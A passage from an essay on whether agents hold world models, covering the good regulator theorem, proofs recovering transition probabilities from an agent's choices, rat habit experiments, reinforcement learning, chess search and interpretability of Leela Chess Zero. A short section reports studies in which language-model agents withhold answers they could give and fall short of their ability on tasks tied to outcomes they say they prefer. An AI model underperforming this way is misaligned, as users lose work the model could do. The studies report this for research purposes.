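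jbkjr replied that we could require the stance to predict behaviour in new situations too, but granted that this takes further assumptions about how the system works inside. Shah agreed. The miswired thermostat shows why they are needed. All winter, someone who said that it wanted the room at 20 °C would have predicted its behaviour correctly. After the electrician's visit the same person would expect it to switch off the air conditioner, and would be wrong. Only the rule inside explains both the successes and the failure.

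### The good regulator theorem

If competence alone guaranteed that a system contained a model, we could know the model was there without inspecting the system. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved something like this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They concluded that a brain, insofar as it efficiently keeps its owner alive, must build models of its environment.

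In this setup, a system is in some state, a regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose that cold, mild and hot days are equally common. A regulator can keep a room comfortable by heating it on cold days, cooling it on hot days and doing nothing on mild ones. If it instead tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to heat the room or do nothing, the room is comfortable on five days in six and chilly on the other, and the entropy of the room's condition is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always heats the room on cold days, the entropy is zero.

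The proof generalises this. If a regulator in a given state chooses at random between responses that lead to different outcomes, it can always lower the entropy by sticking to the response whose outcome is already more common. If the responses lead to the same outcome, choosing at random does no harm but is needlessly complex. So the simplest of the best regulators gives one fixed response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because it maps the system's states to responses. They concede that other regulators may do equally well without being models, but regard these as unnecessarily complex.

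Critics object that this mapping may be trivial. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that a regulator that does the same thing in every state can satisfy the theorem, though it would be odd to say that it models anything. The essay also repeats the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 °F, which counts as good regulation because the entropy is low. In the discussion of John Wentworth's essay *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, one commenter imagines a regulator that does nothing while a city's streets fill with garbage. If fighting the garbage would succeed only sometimes, doing nothing gives the more predictable result.

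Even when the mapping is not trivial, it links states to responses, as the thermostat's rule does. The theorem does not require the regulator to represent what its responses would bring about. Regulation that looks like foresight need not involve such a representation either. Conant and Ashby note that one centre in a cow's brain makes her produce more heat only after her blood has cooled, but that in an icy wind she warms up before her blood cools. Her skin senses the cold first, and a direct link from cold skin to warm muscles would be enough to produce this response without any prediction.

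*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that does cover every good regulator, using a different idea of a model. Here, something is a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, it and its environment stay within a set of good states forever. The paper shows that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment. These beliefs change consistently as the regulator acts and senses, and according to these beliefs, its goal always remains satisfied.

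However, the theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer must always ascribe the same belief to it, roughly that everything is still as it should be. By contrast, the beliefs ascribed to a detective who rules out suspects one by one change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues compare their approach to Dennett's intentional stance and say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. An instrumentalist can therefore attribute a model to anything that regulates successfully. For a realist, though, the theorem doesn't show that a system contains a model, since it applies even to a doorstop.

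### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, require much more competence of the agent and get a more informative result. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the loose term "world model" to video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Richens and colleagues use it precisely, to mean an estimate of each transition probability in an environment. A transition probability is the chance that a certain act in a certain state will lead to a certain next state. It is one of the hypotheticals in Fodor's model: if I do this here, that will follow with a certain probability.

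They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two available acts. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.
- The agent always knows which state it is in, and it never chooses at random.
- The agent can take instructions. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or several sequences joined by "or". The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
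- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have. The number δ is its maximum failure rate.

They assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how anyone trained it. If P is a transition probability and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, they prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

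For example, if P is 0.75 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.23 of the truth at depth 9 and within 0.05 at depth 201. The choices of an agent that can follow longer instructions must therefore encode a more accurate model. This holds even for an agent that often fails, if n is large enough.

To recover the probability, the questioner offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a household robot has learned to use a gas stove with an unreliable knob, which lights the burner three times in four. We don't know this figure and want to get it from the robot. We give it an instruction with two alternatives:

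- Move left first. Then try the knob four times, turning the burner off between tries, and light it at most k times.
- Move right first. Then do the same, but light the burner more than k times.

The robot can't control how often the knob works, so it can only choose the more likely alternative. Its first move shows which one it chose. We start with k = 0 and increase k until the robot moves left.

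| k | Chance of at most k lightings | Chance of more than k | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.996 | right |
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.949 | right |
| 2 | 0.262 | 0.738 | right |
| 3 | 0.684 | 0.316 | left |

The robot switches at k = 3, so we estimate the probability as 3/4. The exact match is partly luck, because four tries can only give multiples of a quarter. More tries give a finer scale but make the goal deeper. With N tries the depth is 2N + 1, so this goal has depth 9. A less competent robot may switch in the wrong place. If δ were 0.7, it would be allowed to move left at k = 2, since 0.262 is more than 30 per cent of 0.738. If it did, we would estimate the probability as 1/2, which is a large error but within the bound.

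We have learned from the robot's choices how reliable the knob is, without ever seeing the burner lit. By repeating the procedure for every state, act and result, we could recover the whole model. This is an advance on ascribing beliefs to a doorstop, where the observer has to supply the model of the environment. A robot whose choices did not depend in some way on how the knob behaves could get the switch right only by luck.

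Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in artificial environments with 20 states and five acts, on agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can recover a model without inspecting it when the agent does use one.

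In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state of their environment and to agents that choose at random. Agents that choose at random must still encode the probabilities, but the result for them requires δ to be below one half and gives a weaker bound.

### Why agents with only immediate goals are exempt

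An agent can be perfect at immediate goals without encoding any transition probability. Suppose the robot only ever has to light the burner with its next act, using either the knob or a match. It should use the knob if the knob works 75% of the time and the match 50%, but also if the chances are 2% and 1%. It needs to know only which act is more likely to work, so we can't infer from its choice how likely either one is to work.

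Richens and colleagues prove this by considering an environment in which every act has the same chance of leading to a given result. Every choice is then optimal, whatever that chance is, so we can't infer the chance even from a perfect agent's choices. A longer goal can make the agent bet on either the successes or the failures of a single act over repeated tries. The point at which the agent switches its bet depends on the act's chance of success, so we can learn more about that chance from its choices.

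The theorem does not apply to the plain thermostat either, because the thermostat has one standing goal and we cannot instruct it to warm the room twice and then let it cool. The theorem therefore requires more than goal-directed behaviour.

### A model that the agent need not consult

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents, and then calls world modelling a crucial missing piece in research on language-model agents. Both claims can be true only if "world model" means different things in them. The theorem guarantees that someone could work out the transition probabilities from a capable agent's choices. That research is aimed at building a model that predicts what the environment will do next, which an agent could use when it chooses.

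Richens and colleagues say that the theorem proves that a world model exists in the agent's policy, but does not show that the agent uses it to plan. The policy is the complete mapping from histories and goals to acts. The 3/4 in the stove example comes from comparing the robot's answers to several different instructions, and the robot gives only one of those answers on any one occasion.

Suppose the robot has a stored table that pairs each value of k with a first move: right, right, right, left. It also has a fixed routine for going back to the stove and turning the knob. The robot's first moves are all correct, and we can recover 3/4 from them. But 3/4 appears nowhere in the table, and when the robot looks up its move, it does not represent how often the burner would light. The table is a cached policy, which an engineer may have calculated or training may have produced by strengthening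 the moves that worked.

Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so an agent that can handle all of them must work out its answers from something more compact than a table. A store of transition probabilities is an obvious candidate. I find this a persuasive reason to look for a model inside very general agents. But the argument assumes that memory is limited, which the theorem does not, and the proof uses only a small set of goals, whose answers would fit in a short table.

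Richens and colleagues also argue that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the activations determine the policy. For a neural network, this is true only of its activations across many different instructions. During a single run, they need to contain only enough information to determine one move. So the theorem doesn't show that the probability is present while the network is choosing, as a successful probe would, let alone that the network uses it.

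The theorem also doesn't answer Shah's question. It assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal we give it, in an environment whose probabilities never change. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose we shut off the gas, tell the robot, and offer it the bet with k = 0. If it consults a stored probability and can revise it when told, it now expects no lightings and moves left, but if it consults the table, it still moves right.

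## Rats pressing levers: a behavioural test for acting on if-then knowledge

We cannot ask a rat why it pressed a lever or tell it that pressing will no longer work. It presses for food much as a person fills a kettle for tea, but most early psychologists explained the pressing without assuming that the rat had any idea what would follow. According to Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect, published in 1911, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and the response that has just occurred there. On this account, after enough food pellets, the sight of the lever triggers a press, and the rat need not expect anything. Edward Tolman thought instead that rats learn what their acts lead to and act on that knowledge.

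Thorndike's account is that a rat pressing a lever follows a cached policy, while Tolman's is that it makes something like an if-then calculation. The rat would press the lever on either account, so the dispute made little progress, as Nelson (2006) recounts in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, until psychologists found experiments in which the rat would behave differently depending on which account was right.

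### Making the food worthless

The best-known of these experiments is outcome devaluation, which has three steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. The experimenter gives the rat some pellets that it has not pressed for, then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few rounds of this, the rat eats far fewer pellets.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing now delivers nothing. The experimenter compares its pressing with that of rats that still like the pellets.

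No pellets arrive in the third step. If they did, Thorndike's rat would slow down too, because each press would bring something nasty and weaken the connection. Without them, a rat being tested has only what it learned earlier, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. It has never pressed the lever and got a disgusting pellet. If it presses less than the other rats, it has apparently put the two facts together, whether or not that counts as inference.

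Illness might also make a rat less willing to press levers in general. To rule this out, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two foods, one earned by pressing a lever and one given free. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. The aversions were about equally strong, but the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the controls. According to Nelson, these rats had earned only 100 rewards, the first 50 for one press each and the rest for about nine presses each.

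A rat that keeps pressing is harder to interpret, because it may know what the lever does without knowing that the food has become unpleasant. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which thirsty rats fell ill once after earning a sugar solution. These rats pressed less only if they had tasted the solution again before the test. Robert Rescorla found that rats pressed less even without a second tasting, possibly because his rats did not have to push open a panel to reach the food. Balleine and colleagues think devaluation directly affects the last act before eating, while earlier acts depend on how the animal has experienced the food.

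### What long training changes

In 1982, Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever with rats that had earned 500, at one pellet per press. He then gave half of each group an aversion to the pellets. In a test without food, the rats with the aversion in the 100-pellet group pressed significantly less than the others in their group, while those in the 500-pellet group pressed about as much as the others in theirs. When the pellets returned in a later session, the rats with the aversion pressed less in both groups. So the 500-pellet rats had also come to dislike the pellets, but their dislike had not affected their pressing in the test without food.

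Adams's other experiments suggest that whether calculation gives way to habit depends on more than repetition. He trained some rats to press about 500 times for only 100 pellets. They still responded to devaluation if the training took two days, but not if it took ten. Another group got most of its pellets free, with the levers withdrawn, and earned no more by pressing than the briefly trained rats did. This group did not respond to devaluation either, so eating many pellets in the apparatus seems to matter as well as pressing.

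Ruth Colwill and Rescorla found that rats could remain sensitive to devaluation after long training, and in one experiment the long training made them more sensitive. Their rats could make several responses and earn more than one food. Dickinson and others suggested that in these conditions rats keep noticing how the food depends on what they do. On this view, habit sets in when the relation between pressing and food becomes so regular that the rat no longer notices it.

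Long training does not seem to erase the rat's knowledge. Nelson describes experiments in which Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross temporarily switched off the infralimbic cortex, a small region at the front of the brain, in overtrained rats. The rats became sensitive to devaluation again, so they must have retained the connection between the lever and the food, and something had been keeping it from controlling what they did.

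### Breaking the link between the act and the food

A second test, contingency degradation, leaves the food as attractive as before but changes what the act does. One measure of the contingency, which Liljeholm (2021) gives in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, is a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose a rat has a 0.2 chance of getting a pellet in any ten seconds in which it presses, and no chance otherwise. The difference between these chances, ΔP, is 0.2. If the experimenter adds free pellets, so that a resting rat also has a 0.2 chance, ΔP falls to zero and pressing is a waste of effort. If pressing delays the free pellets, ΔP is negative.

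In 1998, Dickinson and three colleagues trained rats on two levers until they had earned either 120 or 360 pellets on each. The researchers then delivered a sugar solution about every 30 seconds, but pressing one of the levers postponed it. Both levers still produced pellets as before. The 120-pellet rats pressed the lever that postponed the sugar less than the other one, and the 360-pellet rats pressed the two at similar rates. This test is harder to interpret than devaluation because the sugar arrives during the test. A rat could gradually learn to press the lever less in the way Thorndike described, without understanding why.

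Psychologists call an animal's act "goal-directed" only if it depends on both the animal's knowledge of what the act brings about and the current value of that outcome. By this standard, the thermostat is not goal-directed, because after the electrician's mistake it kept cooling a room that was already cold.

### The trouble with people

Until 2018, only one published experiment had shown that people form habits of this kind through long training. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, some people for one day and others for three. They then let each person eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those who had trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for the snack they no longer wanted.

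De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failures to produce such an effect, two of them with Tricomi's own task. In one of the others, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group had two training trials with each signal, and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected one electrode, told the participants that no more shocks would come to that wrist, and watched whether they still pressed the pedal for it. Longer training did not produce stronger habits. (Thirty-three trials is not much beside a thousand evenings of making tea, so the result hardly shows that people have no habits.)

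Later attempts to induce habits in people have had mixed results. *The evaluation of devaluation* again found no effect of longer training, and suggests that apparent habits in Tricomi's task came from an inadequate devaluation procedure. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) also failed to detect habits using the other test, contingency degradation, in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. But *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game in which longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after about an hour, though the experimenters had to exclude between 30 and 50 per cent of participants.

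These results leave intact the distinction between acting on a consequence and acting on a cue, but they make it risky to assume that a person moves from one to the other just by repeating an action. De Wit and colleagues point out that someone who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit or a weak grasp of what the response leads to. The tests measure only the balance between habit and that knowledge.

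### Two ways of computing a choice

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with learning from rewards, draw a similar line. A model-free system stores a value for each act and changes it after each try:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

Q(a) is the stored value of act a, r is the reward that has just followed it, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the value changes. A model-based system stores the probability of each outcome and works out the value when it has to choose:

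Q(a) = Σ P(o | a) × r(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and r(o) is what each is worth now. In both cases, we assume the system chooses the act with the higher value. In tasks with several steps, both formulas also include the value of what can follow. Liljeholm compares the reward term to the desire in philosophers' accounts of action, and the probabilities to the belief about means and ends.

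In a simple example, a rat has two levers. The left one delivers a sugar pellet on eight presses out of ten, and the right one delivers grain equally often. Sugar is worth 10 to the rat and grain is worth 5. After long training, either system assigns a value of about 8 to the left lever and about 4 to the right, so the rat presses the left. Then illness reduces the worth of sugar to zero.

| System | Left lever after illness | Right lever after illness | First press in the test |
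|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 8 | 4 | left |
| Model-based | 0.8 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | right |

The model-free value has not changed, because the rat has not pressed the lever since it fell ill. If α is 0.1, each unrewarded press during the test lowers the value by a tenth, from 8 to 7.2 to 6.5 and so on. After seven presses it is 3.8, and the rat switches levers. A model-free rat that still liked sugar would switch at the same point, so experimenters need the comparison group.

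Psychologists often treat model-free learning as the mechanism of habit, though the evidence for this in people is not very strong. In an exploratory analysis of the phone game, model-free learning was associated with staying sensitive to devaluation, and model-based learning was associated with neither habit nor sensitivity.

### Storing predictions instead of values

A system can pass the devaluation test without working out a route to its goal. In 1993, Peter Dayan proposed what he called the successor representation. For each act, the system stores how often it expects to reach each later state, M(a, s), and it multiplies these numbers by what the states are worth now:

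Q(a) = Σ M(a, s) × r(s)

Suppose the left lever opens the door to a white room with sugar, and the right lever opens the door to a black room with grain. The system has stored "white room, sugar" for the left lever and "black room, grain" for the right. If sugar then becomes worthless to the rat, the left lever's value drops from 10 to 0, and the rat presses the right lever at once.

Suppose a healthy rat still likes sugar, but the experimenter swaps the foods between the rooms. The experimenter then carries the rat straight into each room, so it learns about the swap without using the levers. A rat using a model-based system can combine the facts that the right lever opens the black room and that the black room now has sugar, so it presses the right lever. A rat using the successor representation presses the left lever and gets grain, because its entry for that lever still lists sugar and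 changes only when the rat goes from the lever to the food.

This system lies between calculation and habit. It represents an act with its consequence and chooses the act for that consequence, which is enough for a simple if-then calculation. But it stores the link between them ready-made, and it could not work out step by step how to get a coat, as Aristotle's man does. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes. A purely model-based system would have adjusted equally well to both, and a pure successor representation would have failed to adjust to changed routes, so people may use a mixture.

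### Model-free training, model-based behaviour

Experimenters often use a two-step task to distinguish model-free from model-based systems. In the rat's version, the left lever usually opens the white room but occasionally opens the black one, and the right lever does the reverse. Suppose the rat presses the left lever, the black room opens, and there is sugar inside. A simple model-free system presses the left lever again because that press led to sugar. A model-based system switches to the right lever because it is more likely to open the black room. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes this switch as characteristic of model-based strategies. Human choices usually fall between the two patterns, so researchers fit them with a weighted mixture. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a mixture in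 which a weight of 0 means purely model-free control and 1 means purely model-based control.

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind tried the two-step task on a recurrent neural network, one whose activations carry over from one step to the next. They trained it by a model-free method on many rounds of the task, with the rewards moving around, and then froze its weights, so it could no longer learn as it had during training. It still kept track of where the rewards were, using only its activations, and it switched after a rare transition as a model-based system would.

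We therefore cannot infer what a trained network does from its training method alone. But the result does not show that Wang's network looked ahead. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Dayan had pointed out in 2015 that a "sophisticated habit" can imitate planning in the two-step task. If the levers' usual destinations never change, a rat could follow the rule "if the last sugar was in the black room, press the right lever". It would switch levers after a rare transition without representing what the lever does. Researchers could detect the rule by changing the destinations. They can also look for a plan inside the network, as they have with a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

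### Devaluing outcomes for language models

In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber proposed a full devaluation experiment for an agent built on a language model in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, but they did not run it. One copy of the agent would train briefly to earn rewards, and an identical copy would train for longer. The experimenters would then make an outcome worthless, either by telling the agent that it was worthless or by silently setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, and test both copies without feedback.

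Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, ran a similar test by changing the goal. They trained models to imitate recorded actions in simulated households, science exercises and an online shop. At intervals during training, they put a model into a recorded situation but gave it a new task that made the recorded action wrong. If the old task was to buy something blue and the new one is to buy something red, a model that still selects blue is behaving like an overtrained rat. In most settings, the models made this kind of mistake more often as training went on. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

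The models behaved much like Adams's rats, but they had mostly learned from demonstrations, not from rewards. One that learned by reinforcement also persisted more at the end of training. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the task with "xxxx" and allowed models to ask what it was. GPT-5.6-Sol, which they had not trained further, acted anyway in 81.3 per cent of its responses in the household setting. It almost always did so when the situation suggested an obvious next step. A person holding a book next to a shelf might also guess what to do with it, so acting without a stated task is weaker evidence of habit than persisting against an explicit instruction.

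Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, changed the worth of the outcome instead. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or numbers of lives saved, and worked out each model's ranking. They then asked for essays, translations and other texts, promising that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the higher-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. When urged to make an effort, the models produced the preferred text in 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so they could have written better texts. Harmful outcomes made the texts worse, so the models did not simply ignore the promised consequences. Still, a model's ranking of outcomes is poor evidence that it will work harder for the ones it ranks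 highest.

Other experiments resemble contingency degradation. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that stopped returning anything relevant. When asked, the agents called its results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but most of them kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7 per cent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered one. When the experimenters made it answer, it was right on 114 of them.

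Like the overtrained rats, these agents seem to have had knowledge that did not control what they did. The smaller models did not respond to the evidence even when told that their searches were limited, which removed a possible justification for continuing to search. They answered only at the last opportunity. Providing a working backup tool made more difference, as two of the four models tested switched to it at the first useless result.

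The effect also varies between models. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, secretly changed which of several equivalent groups of tools worked. Three models stuck to a single routine in half to two-thirds of the periods after a change, while GPT-5.5 did so in only 9 per cent. GPT-5.5 mostly coped by calling several groups at once, which completes the task without identifying the reliable one. When prompted to stay with whatever had just worked and switch after a failure, it moved to the working group far more accurately. Rigid behaviour in such tests may therefore reflect a model's defaults more than its abilities.

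Whether a model writes out its reasoning before it acts can also matter. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), a small model read whether a file was locked, and then read that this had changed. When it acted without writing any reasoning, it tended to follow the outdated information.

Schulz and Scheuber warn that a simple task can have many solutions, so an agent's behaviour in a devaluation test is weak evidence of how it chooses. Their own experiment would use an intervention like the one in the infralimbic cortex. They would silence the pathway that leads from the cue to the response and see whether the agent starts responding to the outcome's value again. This requires a network in which researchers can distinguish that pathway from the one that represents consequences.

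## Chess programs: explicit search and look-ahead inside a network

In some programs nobody has to hunt for the part that represents consequences, because a programmer wrote it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, with the programmer J. C. Shaw, built one of the first in the late 1950s and called it the General Problem Solver. Its method, means-ends analysis, starts from a goal and works back to something the program can do now. One of the puzzles it solved was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves discs between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Suppose a small disc lies on a large one on the left peg, and both must end up on the right peg. The program proceeds roughly like this:

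1. It compares the present state with the goal and finds a difference. (The large disc is on the wrong peg.)
2. It looks in a table for an operation that reduces differences of this kind. (Move the large disc to the right peg.)
3. It checks whether the rules allow the operation. (They don't, because the small disc is on top.)
4. If they don't, it makes removing the obstacle a new goal and returns to the first step. (Move the small disc to the middle peg.)
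5. When an operation succeeds, it compares the new state with the goal again. (The small disc still has to go to the right peg.)

Aristotle's man who needs a coat reasons in the same direction. Newell and Simon used the example of a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school, finds that the car won't start, and so has to get a battery first. The programmers supplied the table, so the program did not discover what each operation does. But it selected operations because of the effects the table listed for them, and that is enough for an if-then calculation.

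### Minimax

In chess, an opponent interferes. The standard way of allowing for this is minimax, which Claude Shannon described for chess computers in 1950. The program lists its own moves, lists the opponent's replies to each, and gives every resulting position a score. It then assumes that the opponent will choose whichever reply is worst for it. If v(a, b) is the score after the program's move a and the reply b, then

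value(a) = the smallest v(a, b) over all replies b,

and the program plays the move with the highest value.

Suppose a program playing White looks one move and one reply ahead and scores positions by counting captured pieces. A pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. It considers three moves:

| White's move | Score if Black captures something | Score if Black captures nothing | Value |
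|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes rook | 5 − 9 = −4 | 5 | −4 |
| Knight takes pawn | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Castle | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The program castles and gives up a pawn. Taking the rook would gain the most if Black overlooked the queen, but the program assumes that Black won't. Once it has scored castling at −1 and found a reply to the knight's capture that scores −2, it doesn't have to examine Black's other replies to the capture, because they can't raise the capture's value.

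Real programs look much further ahead. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. But the small example contains every element of Fodor's model of considered action. The program in the example would also pass the test that psychologists set for rats. If a programmer changes the queen's worth from 9 to 1, the value of taking the rook rises from −4 to 5 − 1 = 4. The program takes the rook on its next turn, without having played any games under the new values.

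One common objection to calling a chess program's search practical reasoning is that the machine finds its moves by brute force, whereas a grandmaster has insight. Daniel Dennett answered this in "Higher Games", published in MIT Technology Review. He argued that Kasparov's brain must also find moves by some process, and that calling the process "insight" only means that Kasparov doesn't know how he does it. Since nobody else knew either, Dennett saw no evidence that Kasparov's means were very unlike Deep Blue's. This is a good reply to someone who is certain that they differ, but it gives no evidence that they are alike.

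A minimax program is more plausibly missing reasoning about the end. The tea-drinker who finds her kettle at the bottom of a packing case can decide that she doesn't want tea that much, but the program can't decide that about winning. Dennett says, in a passage from the same essay quoted in Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue* (2007), that the best computer chess is almost indistinguishable from the best human chess, except that computers don't know when to accept a draw. They can't be bored, embarrassed or anxious about losing. A person offered a draw may weigh the half point against how tired or hungry she is. A programmer could add a rule for accepting draws, but it would only adjust the program's scores.

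That seems to be a real lack, but it affects only part of practical reasoning. Someone who never questions whether to win can still reason about how to win, and the program does at least the calculating part of that reasoning.

### Dennett's queen

Dennett also gave the best-known warning against reading too much into a chess program. In a review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978), he recalled a programmer's complaint that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing the program represented meant "I should get my queen out early".

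Dennett doesn't explain what produced the tendency, but a scoring rule that adds a small bonus for every square a piece can reach could have done so. The queen can't move at all at the start of a game, but it can reach 27 squares from the middle of an empty board, so the search would keep favouring moves that bring it into the open. Each calculation would be about the squares the queen could reach after a particular move, not about early queen moves in general.

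Two descriptions of this imagined program are true in different ways. "It moved the queen to h5 because the queen can reach more squares from there" reports a calculation that took place. "It thinks it should get its queen out early" describes a pattern in the results of many calculations. From Dennett's intentional stance both are legitimate, because both predict what the program will do. However, the program can correct a particular move but not the tendency. If moving to h5 would lose the queen next turn, the search finds this and the program picks another move. But if opponents win game after game by chasing the queen, the tendency remains, because the program has no general rule about queens to revise after those defeats.

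Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a machine has to represent a rule only if consulting the rule is one of the steps in its operation, and in Dennett's program it evidently isn't. But the program must represent actual and possible board positions, because its computations run over them. This fits the theory Fodor defended, in which thinking is a causal sequence of mental representations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998) describes it. The entry also allows for tacit beliefs, such as the belief that lions don't eat with knives and forks, which most people have always held though it may never have crossed their minds.

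Dennett's example remains persuasive despite Fodor's reply. Even if it is useful to describe a program as having certain aims, we can't infer that the program calculates with them. We can find out whether a conventional program does by reading its code, but a neural network has no such code to read.

### A chess network with the search removed

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a search routine. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network without the search routine. The policy network proposes moves by taking in a position and giving every legal move a probability in a single forward pass. A bot using only such a network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

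Leela's developers trained this network to reproduce the results of searches by an earlier version of the engine. The network might therefore have stored the moves those searches tended to select, as a cached policy, or it might have learned to do some of the look-ahead itself.

The network has 15 layers, each with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, components that carry information from one square to another. At the end, the network scores a move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also represent future moves on the squares those moves involve.

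They did not expect to find look-ahead everywhere, since even people judge many positions without it. So they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation, and filtered them:

- They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave more than a 10 per cent probability to any of the player's correct moves, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve it.
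- They kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of the player's correct moves at least 50 per cent.
- They required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, so that there was a single line to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. Sacrifices like this are common in the set. In 83 per cent of the puzzles the first two moves land on the same square, compared with 47 per cent before filtering.

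### Three kinds of evidence

If Leela's choice of the knight move depends on the rook's later move to h4, changing the activations on h4 should disrupt that choice. To test this, the researchers altered each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving a piece. They looked for alterations that made Leela much less likely to choose the correct move but barely affected the smaller network's output, so that simple rules would miss the difference between the two positions. Then they patched activations from the altered position into Leela's run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

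The square that mattered most in the early layers was the one the researchers had altered, as one would expect. In the middle layers it was the square where the third move would land, and in the last layers it was the square where the first move lands. Replacing the activations on the third move's square in the tenth layer cut the odds of the correct move by enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle would, on average, have lowered it only to about 37 per cent.

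The second kind of evidence concerns how information moves between squares. One attention head in the twelfth layer stood out from the others, and it often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square, where it has to be for the network to use it in scoring the first move. Each head has 4,096 numbers, each setting how much information passes from one square to another. When Jenner and colleagues set the number for this connection to zero, the probability the network gave the correct move fell sharply in more than a tenth of the puzzles, by the equivalent of a drop from 50 per cent to 18 or lower. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had much less effect.

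They also found heads that follow the way a piece moves, including 22 "knight heads", which connect squares a knight's move apart, and 29 "rook heads". If the third move puts a rook on some square, the rook heads could carry information about what the rook would attack from there. To test this, the researchers blocked these heads from taking information out of that square, except to the square the rook would come from. The network could then still take account of the rook's move but not of its effects. In 60 per cent of the puzzles this did at least as much damage as a fall from 50 per cent to 18. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

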